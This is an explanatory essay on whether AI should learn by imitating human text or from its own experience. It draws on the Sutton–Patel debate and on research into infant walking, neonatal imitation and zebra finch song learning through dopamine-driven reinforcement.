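# What human cultural learning shows about imitation and experience as routes to intelligence

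## The dispute over machines and the appeal to human learning

People learn some things from their own experience and others from the people around them. A toddler learns to balance by falling over, but she learns what to call a dog, and later how to bake bread, from other people. Psychologists, anthropologists and biologists have long studied how these two kinds of learning combine and how much adult ability depends on each.

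Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how machines should learn, and both sides appeal to how people learn. The leading AI systems begin by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. Some researchers think this is the wrong way to begin, because general intelligence has to come from a machine's own experience of acting and seeing what happens. Others think human writing is a sound foundation for later experience.

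### The basic terms

In engineering, imitation learning means training a system to produce what a human produced in the same situation. It is a form of supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with the right answer. To train a system to steer a car, for example, engineers record a human driver and pair each camera image with the angle of the steering wheel at that moment. They then adjust the system until it outputs roughly the driver's angle when given the same image. The training does not take into account where the car ends up. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a theoretical paper on the method, lists robotics, autonomous driving and text generation as fields that use it.

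Pretraining is the first stage of making a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model learns to predict the next piece of text (a "token", often a word or part of one) in a very large amount of human writing. After "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The human author wrote "Paris", so training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make "Paris" a little more probable next time. Since people wrote the text, this is imitation learning on a huge scale.

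A reinforcement learning system learns from rewards, without being given the right answers. Actions that lead to reward become more likely. A backgammon program can learn this way by playing many games with no feedback on its moves except whether it won. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, the journalist Kahn (2026) compares the method to operant conditioning, the process by which animals learn to repeat rewarded behavior. Any such learner has to divide its time between exploration, which is trying options to gain information, and exploitation, which is using the option that already seems best.

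A prior is what a learner starts with, and it shapes what the learner tries and how it interprets new evidence. In reinforcement learning, priors matter because they affect how often a system succeeds and so gets a reward to learn from. Suppose a problem takes ten correct steps in a row, with twenty options at each step. A system that picks at random succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts, so in practice it never gets a reward and learns nothing. If it already picks the right option half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough to start improving. Developers of language models take advantage of this by pretraining the models before applying reinforcement learning.

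The terms used for learning in people and other animals are different. Individual learning means observing or acting on the world directly, including by trial and error, as when a baby drops a spoon, watches it fall, and drops it again. Social learning is any learning influenced by other individuals or the things they have made. A child who learns about hammers because there is one lying around the house is learning socially, even though nobody has shown her anything. Cultural learning is the part of social learning in which the learner seeks information from others, by copying them, being taught, or inferring what they know and want. Over generations, it can produce cumulative culture, which is skills and knowledge that have improved beyond what one person could work out in a lifetime.

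The word "imitation" causes confusion because psychologists use it more narrowly than engineers do. To psychologists, imitation means copying the form of another's action, while emulation means reproducing the result by one's own method. If a father cracks a walnut by squeezing it against another walnut in his fist, a daughter who does the same is imitating him, and a daughter who uses a brick is emulating him. A language model fits neither description well. It reproduces a writer's words without access to the writer's physical actions, and it has access to the writer's purposes only through those words.

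### Silver and Sutton on the limits of human data

David Silver and Richard Sutton set out the case for learning from experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Silver, his former student, worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind. Silver and Sutton grant that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently, but they claim that imitation "in isolation" has not produced superhuman intelligence across many important subjects and likely cannot.

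Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used up most of the text that could still improve a strong system, or soon will. That limits how far imitation can go, but it isn't a reason to avoid starting with imitation. They also point out that new theorems and technologies lie beyond what people currently understand, so no existing text contains them. Finally, they worry that systems trained on human thought will inherit its mistakes. A system that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton expect machines will have to do the same.

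Their remedy is to train an agent on data it generates by interacting with its environment, using rewards that also come from the environment. They illustrate such rewards with a cake. An expert can read a recipe and judge it good, or somebody can bake the cake, eat it and report whether it was tasty. Only the second judgement measures the result of using the recipe. A system that learns from the expert's judgements can never benefit from a recipe the expert undervalues.

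None of this requires a machine to start from nothing. AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's main examples, is a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trying out steps in a formal proving system. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton also deny that experience and human data are exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and its dealings with humans are part of that experience. This matters because a child's experience is also full of people.

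### Sutton and Patel

Sutton took a harder line that September in an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which Patel transcribes in full in *Richard Sutton*. Sutton said that large language models mimic people, and that they can predict what a person would say but do not predict what will happen. He also said they lack a goal, and he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals.

Patel suggested that imitation might give a model a good prior, one that lets it get answers right some of the time, so that it can then learn from experience. He saw this as the crux. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, and that nothing in a language model's training determines the right thing to say, so there is no truth for the belief to be about. Patel responded that the models that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the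 problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because working out the consequences of assumptions is like planning, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

The argument from missing truth is weaker than it sounds. Sutton himself said that people can supply prior knowledge in reinforcement learning because the reward provides a way to check it. Adding a reward to a pretrained model meets that condition, and it is hard to see why habits learned from text should not count as prior knowledge. His other objection, which is historical, does not have this problem. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be bad, but that in practice it always has been, because researchers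 get locked into it.

Patel then said that children initially learn from imitation. Sutton replied that of course they do not, and asked how old these children were and what happens in the first six months. He said he sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes, and nobody gives them examples of how to move their eyes. A baby may want to make a sound it has heard, he argued, but it has no targets for the movements that would produce the sound. Patel agreed that imitation does not explain everything infants do, and claimed only that it guides them. He compared a child who tries a word and gets it wrong to a model that guesses the wrong token early in training.

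He also asked what school was, if not training data, after Sutton said that normal life never includes data telling a learner which action to take. Sutton took back the "never" but called formal schooling an exception that nobody should base a theory on. He said that squirrels learn all about their world without going to school. He also said that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but that there is "no basic animal learning process called imitation". If people sometimes imitate, or appear to, he considered those extreme cases.

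This exaggerates what psychologists think, since they have studied imitation in children for decades. But this objection does not refute Sutton's narrower point about targets.

Patel next brought up Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist he had interviewed who studies cultural evolution. Sutton asked why anyone would look for what distinguishes humans, since he found what they share with other animals more interesting. Patel answered that no other animal goes to the moon or makes semiconductors, and that people who want to replicate intelligence should want to know what makes this possible. Sutton found the opposite obvious. He thought that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a small veneer on the surface.

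Patel still finished his example, which was about living by hunting seals in the Arctic. A person has to know how to make the bait, find the seal, and prepare the food so that it isn't poisonous, and Patel said no one can reason all of that through. He described Henrich's view that a culture works it out over many generations. Henrich's evidence includes explorers who starved where local people lived well. Patel was happy to compare that slow process of cultural learning to reinforcement learning, but he said each new hunter has to watch the elders and copy them, perhaps with small adjustments. He concluded that the first step has to be imitation, though he allowed that Sutton might see it differently.

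Sutton said, "No, I think about it the same way." He still called it a small thing on top of trial-and-error learning and prediction, though he said it was perhaps what separates people from many other animals.

Each man called his own view obvious. They agreed about how a young hunter learns to hunt seals, but disagreed about how much that should count in a theory of intelligence.

Sutton restated his position more clearly in a 2026 interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He calls learning from others "extremely important" but rejects the idea that it is supervised learning. A pupil hears that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody tells her how to move her muscles to say "Paris". Javed, his former student, adds that if he copied exactly what Sutton's mouth, tongue and vocal cords do, a very different sound would come out. In psychologists' terms,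 the pupil is emulating, because other people supply the result and she finds her own way to produce it.

A language model produces tokens rather than muscle movements, and its training text also consists of tokens, so it receives examples in exactly the form of its own output. Sutton is right that infants never get such examples, but this does not settle whether machines are worse off for getting them.

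### Patel's second attempt

A few days after the interview appeared, Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, tried to state Sutton's view better than he had during the interview and explained where he still disagreed. His main claim is that imitation learning and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other and complementary. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, where the episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it.

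The mathematics mostly supports his claim. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the token the human wrote. If the model guesses a token and earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is *p*, and reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction ∇*p*. Pretraining raises log *p*, so it changes them in the direction ∇log *p*. Since ∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p*, the two directions are the same for any one token, and only the size of the step differs.

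Pretraining still differs from learning by reward in two ways. Pretraining shows the model the right token whatever it would have guessed, while a learner that depends on reward finds out only about the guess it made. The model's guess also has no effect, because the next word of the text is the same either way. Sutton had already made this second point in the interview, when he said that predicting tokens does not influence them. So although the formulas are continuous, a model in pretraining is still the kind of learner he objected to, one whose actions have no consequences.

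Patel responds by asking a different question, whether imitation helps a model learn from the truth later on. As evidence that it does, he cites reinforcement learning on top of pretrained models, which had produced Olympiad gold medals and working software when nobody knew how to get those by starting from scratch. He borrows the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human data to fossil fuel. The supply is finite, but no civilisation could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. He grants that AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games, was better than AlphaGo, which began with them, but notes that AlphaGo was superhuman too.

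He is more careful about people than he was in the interview. Nobody invents their own language or legal system, and he thinks passing these down is closer to imitation learning than to reinforcement learning from scratch. But people do not learn their culture by predicting tokens or by pursuing a single well-defined reward. He suggests that supervised learning might relate to human cultural learning as planes relate to birds. He also notes that the order differs, since evolution produced a creature that learns from reward and can choose to imitate, whereas developers first build a pure imitator and then hope that reinforcement learning will turn it into an agent.

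Patel agreed with much of Sutton's case, including that language models need far too much data, depend on an exhaustible supply of it, and do not go on learning after training. When the only reward is for the final outcome, a model gains about one bit from an episode that may run to tens of thousands of tokens, and animals plainly learn more than that from their surroundings. By December he doubted the current method itself. Patel (2025) wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if a human-like learner were really close, training models on one checkable task after another would be "doomed".

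Sutton and Silver have each started a company. Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab is working on agents whose weights keep changing as they interact with the world. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to Kahn. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe the system it is building as a "superlearner" with no pretraining and no imitation.

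### Four questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several separate questions as one. A person could side with Sutton on some of them and with Patel on the rest.

Sutton's "small thing" and Patel's remark about semiconductors are both answers to the question of how much of a person's competence comes from others, but they concern different competences. Sutton counts seeing, walking and knowing how objects behave, while Patel counts what people can do and squirrels cannot. To support his claim, Sutton would have to show that people cut off from what others know keep most of their abilities, including the ability to make a living somewhere unfamiliar. Patel would have to show that intelligent, healthy adults without inherited knowledge fail in places where people who have it do well. Everyone in the Sequoia interview agreed that the human brain has hardly changed in thousands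 of years. If so, accumulated knowledge explains what people can do now and could not do then, but this comparison between eras doesn't show how much of any one person's ability comes from others.

Evidence that children learn a great deal from their elders does not settle the dispute, because it does not show how they learn it. A child might learn nearly everything from others and still do so by trial and error, with other people supplying only the goal, as in Sutton's "Paris" example. Sutton would need to show that children typically work towards a result through practice and feedback, even when someone has demonstrated it. Patel would need to show that children copy the actions themselves, including steps whose purpose they cannot see, since the seal hunt depends on such steps.

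Somebody, or a long series of people, had to discover how to hunt seals before anyone could copy the method. Silver and Sutton's claim about superhuman ability is also about discovering knowledge that nobody yet has, so Patel cannot refute it by pointing to children who imitate. He could argue that discoveries mostly consist of small changes to copied practices, which would make copying part of how people discover things. That argument is compatible with what Sutton would have to show, which is that the new part comes from individuals testing things against the world and that a population which only copied would stop improving.

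It is unclear whether any of this carries over to machines trained on text, because a human learner has a body, an evolved brain and wants of her own, and can ask the people she learns from what they meant. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* imagined replacing everything about the origin of life in a model's training text with plausible but subtly wrong theories, and expected the model to repeat them slavishly. A student with the same books and no laboratory would probably repeat them too, but the student could go and find a laboratory to test them.

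Patel's side would have to show that text preserves enough of what a learner gets from living people, and that models that start from text can go on to learn from results in areas less tidy than mathematics. Sutton's side would have to show either that starting from human text does lasting harm or that a system can get as far without it. Ineffable Intelligence is trying to show the second. Oak Lab's founders do not really need to show either. Javed told Sequoia that he has no objection to any amount of pretraining, so long as the model can keep learning afterwards. He would still train a new model from scratch, because his algorithms have to learn how to learn during training, and an existing model has missed that part.

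## Babies learning to walk and beginning to imitate

When Sutton asked about the first six months of life, Patel answered that babies that age already try to move their mouths the way they see their mother move hers.

Babies usually start walking at about a year, which is outside Sutton's six months, but researchers have recorded in unusual detail how they practice. Walking is also the kind of skill he had in mind, because a baby can watch other people walk but can't see what their muscles do. Patel's answer is easier to test directly, and psychologists have argued for more than forty years about whether newborns copy faces.

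### Steps and falls

For about a century, researchers studied how babies learn to walk by having them walk in a straight line over an even surface. Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, wanted to know what babies do unprompted. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), she, Cole and colleagues watched 12- to 19-month-olds play freely and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, or about one fall every 140 steps.

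Much of this walking goes nowhere in particular. Babies curve, double back and step sideways, even on open floor. They also don't need an adult to keep them going. One of the researchers wrote in Popular Science that babies took about 4,000 steps an hour when the caregiver wasn't playing with them.

In Adolph's study, new walkers already went farther and faster than expert crawlers, and they fell about as often. Adolph and her colleagues suggest that this is why babies give up crawling, which they do well, for walking, which they still do badly. If so, a baby doesn't have to want to be like the adults around her to start walking, since walking helps her get around better almost at once.

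Babies seem to learn little from the pain of falling. Danyang Han and Adolph examined videos of 563 falls by 138 babies and found that the babies fussed after only 4% of them, while caregivers showed concern after 8%. *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that babies moved about just as much after a fall as before it, and did not avoid the toy or place involved. This is partly because babies are short, light and slow, so a fall involves about an eighteenth of the energy it would if they had an adult's size and speed.

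This does not fit a simple account of learning from punishment, in which a painful result makes the learner less likely to repeat the action that led to it. Babies may still learn from falling, though. Han and Adolph looked at whether a fall put babies off, and a baby could carry on happily while adjusting how she shifts her weight.

### Robots trained on babies' paths

Adolph and her colleagues used simulated robots to test whether it helps learning when falls have only minor consequences, since the same baby can't learn to walk a second time with more serious ones. The robot, taken from a robot soccer competition, is humanoid and 57 centimeters tall. Its walking program has more than 40 adjustable numbers, such as step length and how high the foot lifts, and it can already walk slowly before training.

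In *Variety Wins*, Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018) first asked whether babies' wandering was useful practice or just a sign of poor control. They joined four minutes of walking paths from each of 15 babies at play into an hour-long training course for robots. A robot earned reward for distance covered toward each destination and lost some if it fell or overshot a stopping point. Training adjusted 25 of the numbers controlling its walk to raise the total reward. Other robots trained in the same way on straight lines, circles or squares. The researchers then formed soccer teams of eleven identically trained robots, and each pair of teams played 1,000 matches. The team trained on babies' paths consistently beat the others. In a second tournament, all the teams had trained on babies' paths, and the team with the most varied paths did best.

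Soccer involves a lot of sudden turning, so a robot that has only practiced moving in straight lines is at a disadvantage. The researchers make roughly this point, since getting around a living room also involves a lot of turning.

For the 2024 study, Ossmy and colleagues built five courses from the paths of 75 babies and varied the penalty for falling from zero to 100 times its usual size. They trained robots on every combination of course and penalty, then tested each robot on its training course or on one of the other four. They ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 12,500 simulations. Robots trained with lower penalties walked farther and better, and those trained with no penalty did best. The advantage was larger on unfamiliar courses.

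Suppose a bolder way of walking lets a robot cover *g* extra meters a minute, after allowing for time lost on the ground, but causes *f* extra falls a minute. If each fall carries a penalty of *P* meters, the bolder walk earns more reward only when *g* > *fP*. When *P* is zero, the robot keeps any change that gets it farther, but when *P* is very large, it earns more reward by shuffling along without risking a fall, so it never learns to walk fast.

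Even when *P* is zero, a fall sets the robot back because it covers no distance while lying on the ground, so it still learns from the results of its actions. The experiment is evidence against punishing errors heavily, but not against Sutton's general view of learning, since a system can learn from reward without a separate punishment for each mistake.

The robots are weaker evidence about learning from nothing. Engineers wrote the program that determines where the feet should go, and they set its starting values from tests on a real robot. Training only improved a walk the robot already had. Evolution may give babies something comparable, but we can't tell from the simulations.

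### Moving and being moved

A classic 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein separated seeing from doing in kittens. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for about three hours a day in a kind of carousel. One kitten in each pair wore a harness and walked around inside a striped drum. A bar passed its movements to the other kitten, which rode in a small gondola. Both kittens saw much the same moving stripes, but only the walking kitten caused the movement.

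The kittens that had walked soon behaved normally in tests of visually guided movement. They put out their paws when Held and Hein lowered them toward a surface, and they kept away from an apparent drop. The passengers did neither, because they lacked experience of how the view changes when they themselves move. Weak legs don't explain the difference, since both groups could move around in the dark between sessions.

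This is good evidence for Sutton's view that perception depends on acting, at least in cats. The passengers' situation also resembles what he criticizes in pretraining, where a model's guesses have no effect on the text that comes next. But the passengers caught up after about two days of moving freely in a lighted room. Held and Hein's experiment doesn't show whether their earlier passive looking helped them catch up so fast, which matters to the case for pretraining first and learning from experience later.

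Other people can affect how a baby learns to move without giving her anything to copy. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Motor Development*, compares child-rearing customs around the world. Babies among the Aché, who traditionally foraged in the forests of Paraguay, develop motor skills somewhat later than North American babies. Babies among the Kipsigis of Kenya develop them earlier, as do babies whose caregivers put them through regular exercises. These groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show exactly how much the customs matter. The effect of diapers is easier to isolate because researchers could test the same babies with and without them, and they found that the babies walked more maturely naked.

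All of this is social learning, but it isn't imitation. An adult who exercises a baby's legs or lets her roam changes how much practice she gets, but the baby still has to do the practicing.

Even advice has to be combined with practice. In *Decisions at the Brink*, researchers put babies at the edge of an adjustable drop while their mothers encouraged or discouraged them from going over. The researchers first measured how large a drop each baby could manage. Experienced 12-month-old crawlers managed 12 centimeters on average, while 12-month-olds who had just begun to walk managed about 5. Eighteen-month-old walkers managed 16. How the babies used their mothers' advice depended on how much experience they had crawling or walking. A drop that a new walker could crawl down last month is now too big for her, and nobody can tell her exactly where her new limit is.

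### Whether newborns copy faces

In Patel's example, a baby copies her mother's mouth. This is harder than it sounds because the baby can see her mother's tongue but not her own. To copy a movement, she has to know which of her movements would look like the one she is watching. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. If newborns can solve it before they have had much chance to learn, people are born with some mechanism for imitation.

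In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies a few weeks old or younger could imitate facial gestures. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of their experiments, with babies aged 12 to 17 days. An adult first showed each baby a blank face for 90 seconds. The adult then stuck out their tongue, opened their mouth or pushed out their lips, four times in 15 seconds, and waited 20 seconds for a response. Six students watched videos of the babies without knowing which gesture each baby had seen, and ranked the gestures by how likely the baby was to be copying them. Meltzoff and Moore concluded that the babies were imitating, and other psychologists built theories of social development on the result.

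A baby who sticks out her tongue at an adult doing the same may be copying, or she may do it whenever something interesting is going on. The psychologist Susan Jones reported that four-week-olds also stick out their tongues in response to lights and music. To tell whether a baby is copying, researchers have to show her other interesting things too and compare how often she sticks out her tongue.

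Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, ran the most thorough test of newborn imitation up to that time. They showed 106 babies 11 displays at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. The displays included facial expressions, hand gestures, sounds, a spoon poking out of a tube and a box opening. The researchers could then compare how often babies made each gesture in response to that same gesture with how often they made it in response to the ten other displays.

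Oostenbroek and colleagues found no imitation. The 64 babies with enough data to follow over time stuck out their tongues more often when they saw someone do the same than when they saw a hand, a tube or a box, but no more often than when they saw an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. The researchers could also reproduce the older positive results by leaving out most of their controls. When they compared the tongue only with the open mouth, as many earlier researchers had, babies seemed to imitate at one week and at nine weeks, but the effect disappeared at every age when they used the happy face instead.

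Meltzoff and twelve other researchers objected strongly. Their paper, *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* (Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues, 2018), lists 11 flaws in the study, all of which they think would have hidden imitation. Some of these are hard to dismiss. Newborns cannot make an "ee" sound, so they could not have copied one. Some of the babies were drowsy. The babies also saw each gesture for 30 seconds at most. An earlier review had found that studies showing a gesture for 40 seconds or less detected imitation only 31% of the time, while studies showing it for a minute or more always did.

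They also reanalyzed the data, comparing the tongue display with the average of all ten other displays instead of with each one in turn. On that test, babies imitated tongue protrusion at all four ages, with a fairly small effect of 0.24 to 0.40 standard deviations. They argue that it was unreasonable to require a significant difference from every control, because some comparisons will fail by chance even when an effect is real.

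They are right about the statistics, but the average doesn't show whether babies imitate. It includes a box, a tube and two hand gestures, none of which made babies put out their tongues much, so a baby who simply puts out her tongue at lively faces would pass the test without imitating anything. Over the whole nine weeks, the comparisons that failed were those with the three other silent faces, a pattern one wouldn't expect from chance. The best evidence on Meltzoff's side comes from the nine-week-olds, who put out their tongues significantly more for a tongue than for nine of the ten other displays, but by then people had been making faces at them for nine weeks.

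Other researchers have kept finding imitation in newborns. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, tested 42 babies in their first three days and report that the babies copied tongue protrusion, a head tilt and finger gestures. They suggest that studies which find no imitation have mostly tested babies who were too old, past the first week. Age can't explain why Oostenbroek and colleagues failed to confirm the 1977 result, since their babies were about the same age as Meltzoff and Moore's. Nagy and colleagues also list 23 earlier experiments on babies in roughly their first week, and only one was wholly negative. That record is either strong support for neonatal imitation or a sign that negative results went unpublished.

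*Does neonatal imitation exist?*, by Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, combined 336 results from 26 papers and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations in favor of imitation, which is quite large. But small, imprecise studies tended to report big effects, and no matching small studies reported negative ones, as would be expected if researchers had left their failures unpublished. None of thirteen differences in method, including several that Meltzoff's group had blamed, explained why the studies disagreed, but which research group ran the study did. Six of the sixteen groups consistently found imitation.

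Seven people wrote this meta-analysis, and all of them had worked on the 2016 study, so they were not neutral either. They admit they may have missed some feature of the method that the successful laboratories share. For example, more than half of the papers don't report whether the babies had already seen the experimenter's face, a detail Meltzoff considers important.

On balance, it seems unlikely that newborns have a general ability to imitate. They may copy tongue protrusion, but copying only that would not teach them much. Oostenbroek and colleagues think imitation may begin at around six to eight months, which would mean Sutton picked a good age to ask about.

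### Learning to imitate

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues that babies need no special machinery for imitation because they learn to imitate by association, the same general process by which a dog comes to connect the sound of a bell with food. When a baby waves and watches her own hand, she links the sight of a waving hand to the command that produces the movement. Later, the sight of someone else's waving hand can set off the same command.

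Facial expressions are harder for a baby to copy because she can't see her own face. But adults constantly copy babies, usually without thinking about it. When a baby sticks out her tongue and her father does it back, she sees a tongue come out just as she feels her own do so. After enough repetitions, she links the sight with the feeling. She can also learn this link from mirrors and from games in which she and an adult move together.

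Heyes's account predicts that babies will be best at copying the movements that other people have copied back to them. A study of four-month-olds, which recorded electrical activity in their facial muscles, supports this. Babies whose mothers imitated their facial expressions more also mimicked faces more, but the mothers' facial imitation was unrelated to how much the babies mimicked hand actions. This difference makes sense if babies have to learn the link between seeing and making each movement separately, but it would not be expected if the ability to imitate were inborn.

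In *Longitudinal evidence that infants develop their imitation abilities by being imitated*, Essler, Becher and colleagues observed mothers playing with their six-month-old babies and followed the pairs until the babies were 18 months old. The more a mother imitated her baby at six months, the better the child was at imitating other people at 18 months. More sensitive mothers, who noticed their baby's signals and responded to them promptly, imitated more. In *Origin of cultural learning*, a 2023 press release from the researchers' university, LMU Munich, the psychologist Markus Paulus says that children learn to imitate "because they themselves are imitated by their caregivers".

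These results don't show that being imitated causes babies to imitate more. Nobody told the mothers how much to imitate, and a sociable baby might both attract more imitation at six months and imitate more at 18 months. Mothers who imitate a lot may also do other things that help. A better test would be an experiment that asked randomly chosen parents to copy their babies more. Still, Heyes would predict these results, and together with the weak evidence that newborns imitate, they make her account more plausible than an inborn module for imitation.

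Heyes only partly disagrees with Henrich, whose work Patel relied on. In a 2017 review of his book *The Secret of Our Success*, she and the philosopher Ellen Clarke were sympathetic to his general view that people owe their success more to accumulated culture than to individual cleverness, but they wanted him to say more about the mental processes that make this possible. Heyes thinks those processes are partly a product of culture, so a child learns how to copy as well as what to copy.

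Sutton could accept most of this. He told Patel that animals have no basic learning process called imitation. If Heyes is right, human babies don't either, and they learn to imitate through a kind of learning that other animals share.

But Heyes's account also weakens his claim that babies have no examples showing them which movements to make. When a father copies his daughter's expression, she sees it paired with the motor command that produces it. In machine learning terms, this is an input paired with the correct output, which she supplied by moving first. She can then use what she has learned to copy the expression when someone else makes it. A squirrel may also be good at learning associations, but adult squirrels don't give it these examples by copying its expressions.

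## Learning to sing and to speak: practice towards a copied target

A sound is easier for a baby to copy than a facial expression, because she can hear her own voice and compare it with the sound she is copying. She still has to find the movements of her lips, tongue and throat that produce the sound.

Few kinds of animals learn their sounds by listening. Humans and songbirds do, and researchers can study a songbird's brain much more closely than a baby's. Much of the research is on the zebra finch, a small Australian songbird.

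### How a young finch learns his song

Only male zebra finches sing, and a young male usually learns from his father. The adult song is a nearly fixed sequence of three to seven different sounds, called syllables, each lasting about a tenth of a second. Qi (2024), in *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning*, describes how the young male learns it. Between about 25 and 60 days after hatching, he memorizes his father's song, and hearing it forty times a day can be enough. From about day 40 he also practices. His first sounds are noisy and disorganized, much like a baby's babbling. He then begins to sing recognizable syllables, though they vary a lot from one attempt to the next. By about day 90, after he has practiced tens or even hundreds of thousands of times, his song is stable and closely resembles his father's.

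Once he has memorized the song, he no longer needs to hear his father, but he still needs to hear himself. The best evidence comes from another songbird, the white-crowned sparrow, which can memorize a song eight to ten months before it starts practicing. Sparrows that a researcher deafened after they had memorized a song but before they practiced it developed badly impaired songs. The bird seems to compare each attempt with his memory and keep the changes that bring the two closer together.

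Memorizing and practicing are less separate than this sequence suggests. Leitão and Gahr (2024), in *Babbling opens the sensory phase for imitative vocal learning*, report that babbling starts the memorizing, where biologists had thought it started only the copying. Young finches also learn the same song in different ways, according to Rockefeller University's *Many ways to learn one song*. That makes sense if each bird has to work out the movements for himself.

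### Dopamine as a measure of progress

A young finch isn't fed for singing well, so if he learns by reinforcement, the reward has to come from inside his own brain. The obvious candidate is dopamine, a chemical messenger. A laboratory animal's dopamine neurons become more active when it gets more juice than it expected, and less active when it gets less. In March 2025, two research groups published papers in Nature on whether something similar happens when young finches practice.

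For *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University recorded six young male birds between days 61 and 100. They used a virus to make brain cells produce a protein that glows when dopamine is present, and an optical fiber picked up the light from Area X, a brain region specialized for song. The researchers followed 25 syllables and took 124 acoustic measurements of each rendition, meaning each time a bird sang one of them. They then calculated how close each rendition was to the bird's eventual adult version, compared with the average of the previous 11 renditions.

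For 24 of the 25 syllables, dopamine rose after the renditions that most improved on recent ones, and for all 25 it fell after the worst renditions. These changes occurred about a quarter of a second after the syllable began.

Dopamine also predicted how the song would change. For each run of 150 renditions, the researchers worked out which acoustic change went with the most dopamine. Over the next few hundred renditions, the song tended to move in that direction. To test whether dopamine merely accompanied a change already under way, they also looked at times when the song changed direction sharply. Dopamine was then correlated with the song's new direction but not with its old one.

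These results fit an actor-critic model, a form of reinforcement learning that Sutton helped develop. One part, the actor, selects actions, and another, the critic, keeps a running estimate of how well things usually go. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that go better than the critic's estimate and less likely to repeat those that go worse.

If *r* is the quality of a rendition and *V* is the critic's estimate, the learning signal is *r* − *V*. After each rendition, *V* moves a fraction *α* of the way towards *r*. This makes *V* a weighted average of past renditions, so the signal is

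*r*₀ − *α*[*r*₁ + (1 − *α*)*r*₂ + (1 − *α*)²*r*₃ + …]

where *r*₀ is the quality of the current rendition, *r*₁ that of the one before, and so on. Dopamine should therefore be higher when the current rendition is good and lower when recent ones were good, with the most recent counting most. If dopamine depended only on how far the bird was from his goal, earlier renditions wouldn't matter. Kasdin and colleagues found that they did matter, and that taking about 11 of them into account gave the best predictions on average. Comparing himself with his recent past is useful to a beginner, since all of his early attempts are poor by adult standards and he needs to know which are less poor.

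One weakness is that the researchers judged each rendition by its similarity to the bird's own later song, not to his tutor's. If dopamine reinforced sounds at random, the bird would end up singing those sounds, and the earlier renditions closest to them would still be the ones that had come with more dopamine. A smaller analysis helps address this problem. When a bird was adding an element of his tutor's syllable to his own, renditions that contained that element came with more dopamine than those that didn't.

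Qi, Schreiner and colleagues at Duke University studied young male birds practicing alone in soundproof rooms (*Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, 2025). They trained a program to score how mature each syllable sounded. Dopamine rose whenever a bird sang, even badly, but rose more when he sang well for his age. They also gave some birds drugs that blocked dopamine signals in the song region. Richard Mooney, who led the work, says in Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* that a bird treated this way "still sings a lot" but doesn't seem to learn from it.

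So young finches need dopamine to learn their songs, but this doesn't prove that its rises and falls determine which renditions the brain keeps. Blocking acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, also stopped the learning, even though acetylcholine did not track how well the bird sang. Kasdin and colleagues say that a proper test would raise or lower dopamine after particular syllables in young birds. In a similar experiment on adults, researchers activated the dopamine fibers each time a syllable came out high, and the birds began to sing it higher.

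More recently, in *A synaptic locus of song learning*, Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues (2026) identified the connections where rapid changes to a young bird's song begin. These connections are in the basal ganglia, the larger brain structure that contains Area X. Briefly boosting the activity of the neurons that receive signals through them sped up learning for a short time and had a lasting effect on the song. Together, these findings are strong evidence that finches learn the movements of singing by reinforcement.

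### Finches without a normal tutor

A male zebra finch that never hears another bird sing still sings, but its song is abnormal. In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009) studied 17 males that grew up with their mothers, who don't sing, and then lived alone from day 30 until at least day 120. Their songs had an irregular rhythm, and many of the syllables were noisy, stuttered or drawn out on one unchanging sound. These birds could hear themselves and had months to practice, but they had no memory of a song to practice towards. The researchers found that most of the abnormality came from the lack of a tutor rather than the lack of company.

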